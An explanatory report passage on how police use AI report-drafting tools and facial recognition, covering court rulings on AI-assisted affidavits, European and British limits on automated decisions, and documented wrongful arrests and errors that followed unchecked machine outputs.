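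The best argument against the order is that who types an affidavit has never mattered much in law. Prosecutors often help draft affidavits, officers use templates, and the person who signs is responsible for every word. The trooper had taken responsibility in the usual way. A short conversation under oath, or a copy of the original account, might well have settled Fenzel's doubts quickly. The order also penalized the trooper for disclosing the use of AI. A colleague who pasted the same text into a report without mentioning Truleo would likely have received a finding of probable cause.

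Fenzel said the case could still go forward despite the order, according to ABC News' *DUI suspect released after officer used AI in arrest report* (2026), and ABC15 found that the driver was later charged. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that he then missed a court date on November 12.

The state police told ABC News that the trooper "remains the author of the report". Their policy requires troopers to compare the draft with the body-camera footage, verify times, names, locations and actions, and correct any errors before a supervisor reviews the report. The disclosure mentioned none of these checks. If the trooper did these checks, a sentence or two about what the footage confirmed would have been more useful to the court than a general assurance.

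In the Gilbert case, Fenzel found no probable cause for felony aggravated assault because the narrative lacked the necessary facts. The charge required the alleged victim to have reasonably feared imminent physical injury, but according to the narrative, the suspect had made no specific threats and had not moved toward the alleged victim. A narrative that an officer wrote by hand would have failed for the same reason. Fenzel did find probable cause for the two misdemeanors, disorderly conduct and criminal damage. The use of Draft One affected only how much weight he gave the evidence.

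Gilbert police later gave ABC15 further details, saying a victim had reported that the woman picked up a knife and held it in front of their face, and that relatives had locked themselves in a room. That sounds much closer to an assault. The published accounts don't show whether Fenzel had these details, or whether Draft One, the officer or the witnesses left something out. If the details were missing, the officer should have caught that in review, because one of a reviewer's main jobs is to check each charge against the facts.

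Two days before the Gilbert arrest, the Maricopa County Attorney's Office had emailed police agencies a suggested disclosure. In it, the officer declares the following:

- AI served "solely as an administrative writing aid" for grammar, organization, formatting and clarity.
- The officer provided all the facts, which came from the officer's own investigation.
- AI did not independently establish facts, determine probable cause or form investigative conclusions.
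- The officer personally checked the final report for accuracy and completeness, and takes full responsibility for it.

The office admitted that it didn't know for certain what judges were looking for. Its wording doesn't suit Draft One, which writes the first version of the story from a transcript. It would suit an officer who wrote a full account and had software tidy the English. An officer who used Draft One and signed this text could be making a false statement to a court. The text also doesn't answer Fenzel's question, because it wouldn't let him see which sentences the AI wrote or compare them with what the officer originally said.

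Gilbert police pointed out that the same commissioner had made both findings, and said they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised these concerns. That is a good reason not to read too much into the orders, which don't bind other judges. But it doesn't show that the other commissioners disagree, because some may never have received a report with a disclosure, or may have missed the disclosure.

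Judges may also use AI. The Arizona Supreme Court has declined to ban this but has asked a committee to recommend standards and report on its progress by March 1, 2027. If a commissioner relied on an AI summary of an AI-drafted report, the defense lawyer might be the first person to read the facts closely.

### When an AI error gets into a warrant

Fenzel could act because the trooper disclosed the AI's role. More often, a judge will approve a warrant without knowing that a sentence is false, and the error will come out later, if at all. Two Supreme Court cases largely determine what happens when it does.

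*Franks v. Delaware* (1978) lets a defendant challenge the truth of a warrant affidavit. To get a hearing, the defendant must make a substantial showing that the officer included a false statement knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, not just through negligence or an innocent mistake, and that the judge needed the statement to find probable cause. If the defendant proves this at the hearing, and the affidavit would not have justified the warrant without the false statement, the defendant can have the resulting evidence thrown out.

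Suppose police search a home for a stolen rifle. The affidavit states that a neighbor saw the suspect carry a rifle inside and that the suspect told an officer "it's in the bedroom". The suspect actually said "it isn't in the bedroom", but the software transcribed it incorrectly and the officer missed the error. Even if the officer was reckless, the court would remove only the quotation from the affidavit. The neighbor's account might still be enough to support the warrant, in which case the search would stand.

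In most cases the defendant wouldn't get that far. An officer who reads a fluent draft, believes it and misses an invented sentence is probably negligent at worst. When courts decide whether an officer was reckless, they often ask whether the officer had serious doubts about the statement or obvious reasons to have them. This test can favor the officers who trust the software most, since automation bias is largely an absence of doubt. But training about hallucinations gives officers a reason to doubt every draft, and so do the false sentences that Draft One deliberately inserts. An officer who has deleted one of these, such as a line about a time loop, can hardly claim to have believed the drafts were always true.

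In *Herring v. United States* (2009), officers in Alabama arrested Bennie Herring on a warrant that a neighboring county had withdrawn five months earlier but nobody had removed from the database. They found drugs and a gun. The Supreme Court ruled five to four that prosecutors could use the evidence, since the error was an isolated act of negligence. The majority held that courts should exclude evidence to deter deliberate, reckless or grossly negligent conduct, or in some circumstances "recurring or systemic negligence".

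Courts have barely begun to apply these rules to AI drafts, so the outcomes below are only educated guesses:

| What happened | Likely fault | Likely result for the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The officer checked the footage but misheard a muffled word | Innocent mistake or negligence | The court admits it |
| The officer signed without opening the footage, although policy required it | Negligence, or recklessness if there were clear reasons to doubt the draft | Uncertain |
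| The officer noticed that the draft contradicted their own memory and left it in | Knowing or reckless falsehood | The court removes the sentence and reassesses the warrant |
| The department knew that the software often mixed up speakers and changed nothing | Possibly systemic negligence | The court might exclude it under *Herring* |

The last row matters most for AI, because software can repeat the same kind of mistake across thousands of reports. It is also hard to prove, because a defendant would need to show a pattern, and a department that keeps neither the drafts nor a count of corrections has no record of one to disclose. Not knowing its error rate could therefore protect the department in court. *Herring* also involved a withdrawn warrant, not a false affidavit, so a court might refuse to extend it to false affidavits.

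On November 6, 2026, US District Judge S. Chad Meredith applied a test like the one in *Franks* to AI evidence. He let *Osorio v. Kilmer* proceed, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). In that case, a man jailed after a mistaken facial recognition match is suing the Kentucky detective who obtained the warrant. Meredith wrote that the Constitution forbids arrests based on "nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI".

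Diario Judicial's *Que el algoritmo no te mande en cana* gives his reasoning in more detail. A warrant that looks valid normally defeats a false-arrest claim, unless the officer knowingly or recklessly made misleading statements without which it wouldn't have been issued. The detective had sworn that he found the suspect's photo using "investigative tools", without mentioning AI. The rest of the affidavit described the crime but not who had committed it. Under the detective's department policy, a match was only an investigative lead, so he had reason to know that it wasn't enough.

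The detective cited an earlier case in which an officer had relied on an FBI file without verifying it. Meredith replied that failing to check the FBI's work is materially different from failing to corroborate an AI result at all. He imagined a detective who picks a bank robbery suspect by consulting a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives random answers, and then cites "investigative tools" to the judge. He wrote that facial recognition is probably more reliable, but that trusting either without question is wrong in much the same way.

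These facts are still allegations. The detective denies wrongdoing and could still win immunity from the suit once both sides have produced their evidence. The reasoning also fits a face match better than a drafted report, because the officer who signs a report was usually at the scene and knows things independently of the software. But the reasoning does make vague descriptions of AI risky for the police. Defense lawyers are already learning to ask whether an affidavit honestly described how the officer knew something. Criminal Legal News' *Digital Parallel Construction* recommends this challenge when officers use generative software to enhance an image and then "see" something that the original didn't contain.

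### European and British limits on automated decisions

American courts mostly ask whether the officer's evidence was good enough. European law also regulates how much of the decision a machine may make.

Article 11 of the EU's Law Enforcement Directive requires member states to prohibit decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have an adverse legal effect on a person or significantly affect them. National or EU law can authorize exceptions, but it must then give the person at least the right to have a human intervene. An arrest that followed automatically from a match would clearly fall under this rule.

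Article 11 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so the police could claim that a human made the decision even if an officer only glances at every match and always approves it. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), which concerned a similar rule, the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender then draws strongly on it. If courts apply the same reasoning to the police, a nominal check may not be enough to avoid Article 11.

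The EU's AI Act gives more detail on how the check should work. Under Article 14, a person overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, reject or reverse its output, and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. Separate checks are better than two signatures on one text, provided the second person checks without knowing the first person's answer.

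But the two-person rule doesn't cover one-to-one verification, such as checking that a traveler matches their own passport. Police, border control, migration and asylum authorities also don't have to follow it where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. For police, this exception removes the guarantee in a setting where a wrong match can put someone in a cell. A country could use the exception sensibly, for example in an emergency search for a kidnapped child, but Article 14 doesn't limit it to emergencies.

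Report drafting isn't on the Act's list of high-risk police uses either, so a tool like Draft One may fall outside Article 14 unless a force also uses it for a listed purpose, such as judging whether evidence is reliable.

In Britain, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced a rule that police needed specific legal authority to make a significant decision about someone solely by automated means. Police now have more freedom to make such decisions, but they must tell the person and let them comment on the decision, contest it and ask for human intervention. Police can skip these safeguards for reasons such as avoiding harm to an investigation, but then a human must reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, including the biometric data that facial recognition uses.

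A decision counts as solely automated under the new law if there was no "meaningful human involvement" in making it. Clicking "approve" without looking presumably isn't meaningful, but the law doesn't specify how much time, knowledge or authority the person needs.

| Rule | What it requires | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU Law Enforcement Directive, Article 11 | No solely automated decisions with serious effects unless the law authorizes them with safeguards | Applies through national laws, which were due by May 2018 |
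| EU AI Act, Article 5 | No predictions that someone will commit a crime based solely on profiling or personality, and no adverse decisions based solely on live remote biometric identification | Has applied since February 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Effective human oversight of high-risk systems, with two people for remote biometric identification | Originally due in August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to December 2027 |
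| UK Data Protection Act 2018, as amended | Safeguards for significant decisions without meaningful human involvement | New version has applied since February 2026 |

European police therefore already face a ban on fully automated arrests, but most of the detailed duties that would make a human check effective are still to come. In Britain, the older requirement that the arresting officer personally suspect the person being arrested probably protects people from automated arrests better than the new data law does.

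### What a human decision adds

Rules that require a person to decide on an arrest have four main justifications. An officer can take responsibility for the arrest, and can face discipline, a lawsuit or a perjury charge for lying about it. The officer can give reasons for the decision. At the scene, the officer can notice context that no recording captured, such as a neighbor quietly shaking her head while the complainant talks. Finally, a defendant can challenge the officer in court.

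The ability to challenge the decision is probably the strongest of these. Resch lists questions that Ferguson suggests for the officer who reviewed an AI draft, including which source material they consulted, how long they spent comparing the draft with the recording, and what discrepancies they found. A court learns something useful even if the officer can't answer. If the officer admits to spending 40 seconds on the review, a judge can give the report less weight. A defense lawyer could examine the software's logs or hire an expert, but nobody can question the software under oath.

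Responsibility is a weaker argument for requiring a person than it first appears. Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver. When the system fails, people blame the nearest human, who may have had little control over it, and the system's reputation survives. The suggested disclosure in Maricopa County closely fits this description. The officer accepts full responsibility, although Truleo or Axon designed the software, the chief bought it, and somebody else decided how many minutes a report should take. Officers can reasonably be held responsible for what they saw and did, but the department should answer for software that it knows regularly swaps speakers.

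Ben Green makes a broader objection in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He examined 41 such policies and argued that people generally can't do the oversight the policies expect. He also argued that promising oversight makes things worse by legitimizing flawed tools that governments might otherwise have to reject. A police chief can end a discussion of hallucinations by replying that an officer checks every report. Green proposes that agencies produce evidence that the proposed oversight works before they adopt a tool.

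The evidence on report review mostly supports his argument. Supervisors in the blind experiment rated AI-assisted reports as less accurate but approved them just as often. This is a reason not to rely on oversight to make a bad tool acceptable, but it doesn't justify letting the tool decide on arrests. If officers can't reliably catch a system's errors, removing the officers would leave all the errors in place.

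A harder objection is that human decisions are biased too. Emma Pierson and colleagues (2020) analyzed nearly 100 million US traffic stops. Black drivers made up a smaller share of those stopped after dark, when a driver's race is harder to see, and officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on less evidence than white drivers. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues (2018) studied judges' bail decisions in New York City. They estimated that an algorithm could have reduced missed court dates by up to about a quarter without jailing more people, and could have reduced racial disparities at the same time.

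This is good evidence against trusting human judgment by default, but it doesn't transfer easily from bail to arrests. A bail algorithm predicts whether a defendant will return to court, and the court later finds out whether the prediction was right, at least for the defendants it released. Nobody keeps an equally clear record of which arrests were justified. A model trained on past arrests would partly learn whom officers chose to arrest, including any bias in those choices.

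Adding human review to a fair algorithm can also reintroduce bias. Alex Albright (2019) studied a Kentucky reform that recommended release without a cash payment for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges were more likely to override that recommendation for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. The power to reject a machine's output makes a human check meaningful, but it can also make the results less fair, so a department that gives officers this power should record how they use it.

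Police could get some of the benefit of software without letting it decide on arrests by using it only to question them. Before an officer books someone for a felony, a program could compare the narrative with the legal elements of the charge and flag any that are missing, such as evidence that the victim feared injury. The officer would still need their own evidence to make the arrest, and the absence of a warning would never count as evidence. In the Gilbert case, such a warning might have led the officer to ask another question at the house or drop the felony charge. An officer who learns which fact is missing may be tempted to make it up, so the program should save the narrative before it shows the warning.

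## Arrests and police actions that followed machine errors

Police have jailed innocent people, pointed guns at a teenager and given false advice about football fans after software made errors. In nearly every case, someone was supposed to check the output first. The checks failed in different ways, and fixing one failure would often not have prevented another.

### Robert Williams and the lineup

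Facial recognition software compares a photo of an unknown person with a database of known faces and returns the most similar ones. In 2018 someone stole watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. The police had two blurry surveillance photos of the thief, and the software returned a picture of Robert Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him at his home in front of his wife and young daughters, and he spent 30 hours in an overcrowded detention facility, sleeping on a cement floor, according to Metro Times.

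A detective and a magistrate each had a chance to prevent Williams's arrest. The detective showed a photo lineup that included Williams to a store security worker who had seen only surveillance video of the theft. The worker picked out Williams, and the detective then applied for a warrant. According to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*, Williams's lawsuit alleged that omissions in the application misled the magistrate and that the city had no policy on using facial recognition.

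The magistrate lacked one of the five conditions for a real check, access to the source, because the application didn't fully explain where the name had come from. The detective had the photos and plenty of time, but no policy explaining how little a match proves.

The lineup seemed to confirm the match but added almost no evidence. In an ordinary lineup, the police suspect someone for a reason other than their face, such as a phone that was near the store, and mix that person's photo with others that fit the description. A witness who is guessing will usually pick somebody else. But when the suspect comes from a face search, their photo was selected from a huge number of faces because it resembles the thief, while the other photos fit only roughly. A witness who picks the closest face will tend to pick the one the search returned, because both rely on the same resemblance. Phil Mayor, an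 ACLU lawyer, calls this a "rigged lineup" in Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024).

Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Suppose the police put 100 suspects in lineups, half of them guilty, and witnesses pick out 80% of the guilty ones:

| | Ordinary lineup | Lineup built from a face match |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a witness picks an innocent suspect | 10% | 60% |
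| Guilty suspects picked | 40 | 40 |
| Innocent suspects picked | 5 | 30 |
| Share of picks that are correct | 89% | 57% |

Half of the suspects were guilty before any lineup. The share was 89% among those picked from an ordinary lineup, but only 57% among those picked from a lineup of lookalikes. A detective will probably treat both results as an eyewitness identification. The evidence in Williams's case was even weaker, because the person choosing had compared the photos with footage of the same man the software had searched for.

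According to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*, lineups of this kind led to every known wrongful arrest involving facial recognition in Detroit. One was the 2023 arrest of Porcha Woodruff for a carjacking. She was heavily pregnant and the carjacker was not visibly pregnant, a difference that anyone comparing her with the description of the crime could have noticed.

### What Detroit agreed to change

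Detroit settled in June 2024 and paid Williams $300,000, according to White (2024), in *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect*. The new rules, which a judge can enforce for four years, are in the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (2024):

- A match plus a lineup identification is not enough for an arrest or a warrant request. The police also need independent, reliable evidence.
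- Investigators can't hold a lineup at all until they have an independent reason to suspect the person.
- The witness must have seen the crime and must not learn about the match. The lineup can't include a photo that came from the face search, and the witness looks at one photo at a time.
- Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on each match before it goes to the investigator.
- If the case leads to charges, the prosecutor receives the forms describing the search, including the original photo, any editing and everything about it that makes a match less reliable.

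The ACLU's *Summary of Detroit Facial Recognition Settlement Agreement (Williams v. City of Detroit)* (2024) adds that two supervisors must approve a warrant request.

The rule on independent evidence provides most of the protection against a mistaken match. Using a different photo of a lookalike in the lineup doesn't help much, because the person still resembles the suspect. The extra signatures may not help much either, since three people comparing the same two faces can easily make the same mistake.

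The examiner must state on the form how many other photos of the same person were in the database. If it held six photos of a man and the software returned only one, the other five are a reason to doubt the match. The form must also warn that a result "will always be false" if the offender has no photo in the database. In that case, the software can still return the most similar face it has.

Detroit now allows searches only for certain violent crimes and first-degree home invasions, so nobody could run one for a shoplifting case like Williams's.

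### Face matches since Detroit

The settlement binds one city, and similar arrests have continued elsewhere. In April and May 2025, a woman used stolen identities and fake ID cards to defraud banks in Fargo and West Fargo, neighboring cities in North Dakota. Clearview AI, a commercial face-search product, matched a photo from one of the cards to Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, about 1,200 miles away. West Fargo police reviewed the match and declined to seek charges because nothing corroborated it, but Fargo police obtained a warrant.

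US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on July 14, 2025, while she was babysitting four children. Prosecutors dropped all charges on December 24. By the time she got out of jail, she had lost her home, her car and her belongings. Most of these details come from her lawsuit, as reported in Attack of the Fanboy's *How did an AI facial recognition match land a Tennessee grandmother in jail for months?* Fargo did acknowledge investigative errors in March 2026.

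The case is close to a natural experiment, because two departments had the same facial recognition match and only Fargo made the arrest. According to Biometric Update's *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, West Fargo's policy forbids officers to rely on a match alone. The complaint alleges that the Fargo detective never checked travel or financial records that placed Lipps in Tennessee, and ignored a tattoo on her neck that the woman in the bank footage didn't have. The complaint also alleges that Fargo presented the match as a positive identification without disclosing that nobody had verified it. If so, the judge who approved the warrant was in the same position as the magistrate in Detroit.

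Robert Dillon's lawsuit, filed in Florida in June 2026, describes a similar failure. After a man tried to lure a child at a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, facial recognition software listed Dillon among the possible matches to grainy footage. According to the complaint, quoted in Common Dreams' *Florida Man's Wrongful Arrest Suit Highlights Dangers of AI Facial Recognition*, the officer treated this as a near-certain identification and omitted evidence that pointed away from Dillon from the warrant application. The officer also failed to consider that the suspect was supposedly a regular customer, while Dillon lives more than 300 miles away.

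In September 2023, the system at a casino in Reno, Nevada, matched Jason Killinger to a man the casino had banned for falling asleep there. The police officer had evidence against the match, because Killinger was carrying several forms of ID, including a state driver's license with his photo and a name different from the banned man's. The officer, a rookie, phoned his sergeant, who told him to arrest Killinger and use fingerprints to establish his identity. The officer said he suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the Department of Motor Vehicles.

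Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* reports that the officer took full responsibility in a January 2026 deposition and agreed that the match had needed corroboration. Reno had no policy on facial recognition. Both men had the time and authority to let Killinger go, but they trusted the match so much that they treated his valid license as evidence of a bigger crime.

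Police can also arrest the wrong person when the software's match is correct. A sex offender near Jacksonville took two photos from another man's Facebook page and sent them to an undercover officer posing as a 13-year-old girl. The sheriff's office searched for the face and found the man in the photos, a supermarket assistant manager with two children. Officers arrested him, and a court later ordered him to live apart from his children. The software had identified him correctly, but nobody established that he had sent the photos, a mistake that more accurate software would not have prevented.

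The same office arrested Jalil Richardson, of Charlotte, North Carolina, over a stolen car in June 2026. Biometric Update's *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, which covers both cases, says the software identified him "at 85 percent accuracy". Such a figure normally measures how similar two images are, not the chance that they show the same person. The office can search about 40 million photos. If only one stranger's photo in a million looked that similar to the suspect, a search would still return about 40 wrong ones.

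### Sixteen known arrests

Attack of the Fanboy reported in September 2026 that Clare Garvie of the Policing Project had counted at least 16 known wrongful arrests after a facial recognition match. The ACLU had counted 14 in April and at least 15 in June. The true number is almost certainly higher, though nobody knows by how much.

Wrongful arrests that follow machine errors are slow to emerge. The ACLU's 14th documented case was that of Kimberlee Williams, whom police arrested in Oklahoma in 2021 on a Maryland warrant. According to her lawyers, she had never been to Maryland, and she spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges. Eurasia Review's *A Face Match Is Not An Arrest Warrant* notes that the ACLU counts documented cases and does not estimate a national total. A rise from 14 to 16 within months may therefore reflect old arrests coming to light as much as new ones.

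Many people never learn that software suggested their name. An ACLU lawyer says that some police deliberately don't record their use of AI. The detective who sought the warrant for Alain Vizcay Osorio in Kentucky wrote only of "investigative tools". A defendant who pleads guilty to get out of jail sooner will probably never find out that software was involved.

The known victims also tend to have unusually good alibis. Lipps was 1,200 miles away and Dillon lived 300 miles away. Prosecutors dropped the charges against Osorio after he showed that he wasn't at the bank when someone presented the check, according to ID Tech. An innocent man who lives near the crime scene and was home alone has a much harder time proving a mistake, even if the software misidentifies people like him just as often.

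Killinger's lawyers allege that officers in Reno have made thousands of unlawful arrests based on face matches. No court has tested that claim, and an arrest can be unlawful even if the match was correct. But if even a small fraction of those people were innocent, the national count is far too low.

### The cancelled gun alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was chatting with friends outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had just eaten a bag of Doritos and put the empty bag in his pocket. Allen told The Baltimore Banner that several police officers pulled up, pointed guns at him, handcuffed him, bent him over the hood of a police car and searched him, finding the bag.

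Software from a company called Omnilert had flagged him. It searches images from the school system's 9,500 cameras for guns and sends possible ones to people for review. Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) published this timeline:

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends an alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a school-safety specialist from the police department review the alert and cancel it |
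| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives |

This check appeared well designed. Trained reviewers with the authority to reject the alert looked at the image, correctly cancelled the alert within about two minutes and left a record. Police still arrived 17 minutes after the cancellation, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

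The alert had gone to 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department, most of them only for their information. The principal opened the video link in the text message and enlarged the image. Maryland's Inspector General for Education found that someone zooming in on a phone could overlook the separate text saying the alert had been canceled. The principal tried to reach the safety staff, reported the alert, and noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the grounds, according to The Baltimore Banner.

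All five conditions concern the reviewer, and none of them covers this failure. The system alerted the principal before the review was finished, so the principal could act on an alert that the reviewers had already rejected. In practice, the software sent those 15 recipients unreviewed warnings.

The simplest fix would be to send the awareness message only after the reviewers have confirmed a threat, but that would delay it by a minute or two, a serious problem if the gun is real. A compromise would be to send the alert at once with a link that shows its current status, with "cancelled" written across the image if it has been cancelled. The school's officer and the precinct could also ask whether the safety staff validated the alert before sending anyone. The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people get alerts, replacing text messages with the Omnilert app so everyone sees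 the same format, and training staff twice a year.

Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police, so an unconfirmed alert is probably false. That is hard to remember when looking at an image of a possible gun. The school system described training for administrators, but the inspector general couldn't verify that they had received it because there were no attendance logs.

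Allen is Black, and his grandfather suspects racial bias. The inspector general found none, reasoning that the software analyzes only the object and its movement, not the person's race. But software can make more mistakes about dark-skinned people without using race as an input, so someone would have to compare its false alarms across skin tones to check for bias.

### The football match that never took place

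The British case involved a different kind of software and no arrest. In October 2025, West Midlands Police advised a safety group at Birmingham City Council on whether fans of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv should attend a match at Aston Villa. The group banned them. In a report to the group, the police stated that Maccabi's most recent match in Britain had been against West Ham on November 9, 2023.

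There was no such match. *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026) reports that an employee told inspectors it came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it "an AI hallucination". West Ham played the Greek club Olympiacos in a European match that evening.

The group decided to ban the fans on October 16, but the invented West Ham match appeared in a written report for a further meeting on October 24, so it doesn't explain the original decision. AI may still have affected that decision. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) found that a police letter of October 10 already contained questionable claims about disorder at a Maccabi match in Amsterdam, and that some of those claims came from an AI search.

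The public documents don't show which errors came from Copilot and which were the officers' own. The October 24 report said that Maccabi fans had thrown innocent people into a river. Dutch police told Cooke, the chief inspector of constabulary, that one Maccabi supporter had ended up in a canal, apparently thrown in by members of a pro-Palestinian group. The report also gave the number of Dutch officers as 5,000, while the Dutch police put it at 1,200. The chief constable later described the 5,000 as a "professional assumption", so that figure may well have been a human error.

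Several people should have caught these mistakes. Cooke found that some material in the report had bypassed the force's intelligence structure, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing it. Senior officers approved the report anyway. The safety group asked for a clearer rationale but didn't challenge the answer, even though the events in Amsterdam were on public record.

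Readers of the report had no access to its sources and couldn't tell whether a sentence came from Dutch police, a newspaper or Copilot. Anyone with a list of fixtures could have found in a minute that the West Ham match never happened, but nobody had a reason to check. Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the force's assessment. The report argued that the visitors were a risk, so a false detail about an earlier visit didn't stand out.

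An officer had thrown away his handwritten notes of the meeting with the Dutch police after turning them into an email. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, told members of Parliament in December that the match came from "social media scraping", and on January 6 that his force did not use AI. By then, people inside the force knew about Copilot, but apparently nobody had told him. He corrected his evidence six days later.

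Fans lost the chance to see their team, and the force damaged its relationship with the local Jewish community. These harms are harder to measure than a night in jail. But the group might have banned the fans even with accurate information, because the police also had intelligence that some people in Birmingham planned to "arm themselves" against the visitors. Cooke found no evidence that antisemitism played a part in the advice. The police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), is investigating Guildford, three officers and a staff member who allegedly used the AI searches. It had announced no findings as of August 2026 (IOPC, 2026).

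### A use-of-force report from one sentence

An immigration agent near Chicago asked ChatGPT for a use-of-force narrative, giving it only a brief sentence and several images. Any detail in the narrative beyond these had no source, unless the agent added it afterwards.

The agent was best placed to review the report because they had been there with a camera running. Supervisors could also have compared the report with the footage. Judge Ellis (2025), in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem*, doesn't say what the agent did with the text or whether anyone checked it.

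Ellis found many conflicts between the agents' accounts and the video in that case, and not all of them can be blamed on ChatGPT. One agent wrote that protesters were "becoming increasingly hostile", but the footage showed them just standing there when agents first used force. Other reports stated that a cyclist threw a bike at agents, while the video showed agents taking a protester's bike and tossing it aside. Nothing links these passages to AI, and Ellis's criticism of ChatGPT applies only to the extent that agents used it.

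The reports influenced later evidence. A Border Patrol official who had been in the field only four or five times during the operation based much of his sworn declaration on use-of-force reports. He had also watched some footage but couldn't recall how much. Ellis refused to rely on his general claims. If one of those reports had contained a ChatGPT narrative, his declaration to a federal court could have included an unsourced statement about an event he never witnessed.

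An appeals court threw out Ellis's injunction on March 5, 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *Seventh Circuit Formally Vacates Injunction on ICE Use of Force* (2026), the majority called the order "overbroad" and "constitutionally suspect" and said the case appeared to be moot. Those reasons concern what Ellis ordered the agents to do and don't change what the camera recorded, but her opinion is now weak authority for anyone challenging an AI-written report.

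### Different failures need different fixes

A department that has just had one of these failures will usually promise more training and a more careful review. That would have helped in only some of them:

| What went wrong | Where | Would a closer look at the output have helped? | What would probably have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police treated a lead as proof | Fargo, Jacksonville, Reno | Sometimes, as with the neck tattoo | Requiring evidence that doesn't depend on the face |
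| The confirmation wasn't independent | Detroit | Probably not, because a lookalike looks right | Finding other evidence before holding a lineup |
| The correction didn't reach the people who acted | Baltimore County | No, the reviewers had already rejected the alert | Showing the cancellation wherever the alert appears |
| The text had no source | West Midlands, Chicago | Only if the reader asked where each claim came from | Attaching a source to every factual claim |

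The categories overlap. In Reno, the sergeant's advice was also a confirmation that wasn't independent, because he had only the officer's account over the phone. In West Midlands, a correction wasn't passed on, since the force knew about Copilot before its chief constable denied using AI.

Unsourced sentences are probably the easiest of these problems to prevent. If the report's author had needed to link to a source for the West Ham match, they would have discovered the error while looking for one. A source can be wrong, but a reader can open it and check. It is harder to overcome a detective's belief in a facial recognition match. Experiments on automation bias suggest that warnings alone are not enough, and the Reno officer made the arrest despite having seen the man's valid driver's license.

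### What a handful of cases can't measure

These cases can show how a check fails, often minute by minute, but they can't be used to estimate how often checks fail, because they became public after something went wrong and somebody could prove it. When a detective discards a wrong match, there is no lawsuit and usually no news story. West Fargo's decision is known mainly because its neighbor made the opposite one. The frog in the Heber City report got attention because it was funny, unlike most caught errors.

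Calculating a failure rate requires a count of all outputs, including the harmless ones. Police in Western Australia published such figures for a 2026 trial of live facial recognition, which scans people as they pass a camera. According to Eurasia Review, the system scanned more than 905,000 faces and produced 209 alerts, of which eight were wrong. The police gave the error rate as 0.0009% of faces scanned. Almost 4% of alerts were wrong, and this rate is more useful to an officer deciding whether to stop someone. Neither rate covers what officers did after the eight wrong alerts.

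The New York Police Department's policy requires a second examiner and a supervisor to review possible facial recognition matches before investigators receive them. Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches* reports that a city watchdog examined logs for 2024 and 2025 and found that about 33% of the Intelligence Division's searches were marked as not reviewed by a supervisor. The watchdog acknowledged that the written requirements were ambiguous. Units also did not document the second examiner's review, so nobody could confirm that it had happened.

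Even that figure counts missing reviews, not wrongful arrests. To count wrongful arrests, a department would have to follow each match to the end of its case and ask what other evidence there was. Detroit's settlement required a similar audit of every arrest and warrant that followed a face match between February 2017 and August 2023. If the auditors found a case that depended only on a match, or on a match and a lineup, the department had to tell the prosecutor, even if the person arrested had never complained.

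## Who should supervise the system

An officer who signs a report has checked one document. Even thousands of honest signatures don't show whether the software and its users produce accurate reports across thousands of cases. The British government's *Police use of artificial intelligence (AI) factsheet* makes a similar distinction by asking forces to be clear about who is accountable for an AI tool's performance and who is accountable for using its output.

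### Checking one report and checking thousands

Suppose 100 officers each sign 20 AI-drafted reports a month, and 2% of the drafts contain a material error. The vendor then updates the language model, and the error rate doubles to 4%. Across the department, faulty drafts rise from 40 a month to 80. But the average officer's count rises only from 0.4 to 0.8, and about 44% of officers will get no faulty drafts in the first month after the update. An officer who finds an error will correct it without knowing that colleagues are also finding more of them.

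A department-wide tally of corrections would count only the errors that officers noticed. In a Carnegie Mellon exercise described by the Federation of American Scientists, experienced officers corrected prewritten reports that contained hallucinations, omissions and events in the wrong order. They missed many of the problems, including a false statement that a suspect was holding a knife when police encountered him. Nobody had trained these officers to edit AI text, so trained officers might do better. Still, to find any kinds of error that officers tend to overlook, someone has to compare approved reports with the recordings.

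The two jobs also lead to different remedies. An officer who notices that a draft has swapped two speakers can correct the sentence, but someone who has compared 150 reports with their recordings might notice that most swaps happen inside patrol cars and ask the vendor to fix the cause.

Each report still needs an individual check, even if 98% of a department's reports are accurate, because the high average doesn't help a defendant whose report is one of the other 2%.

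### What each profession can see and stop

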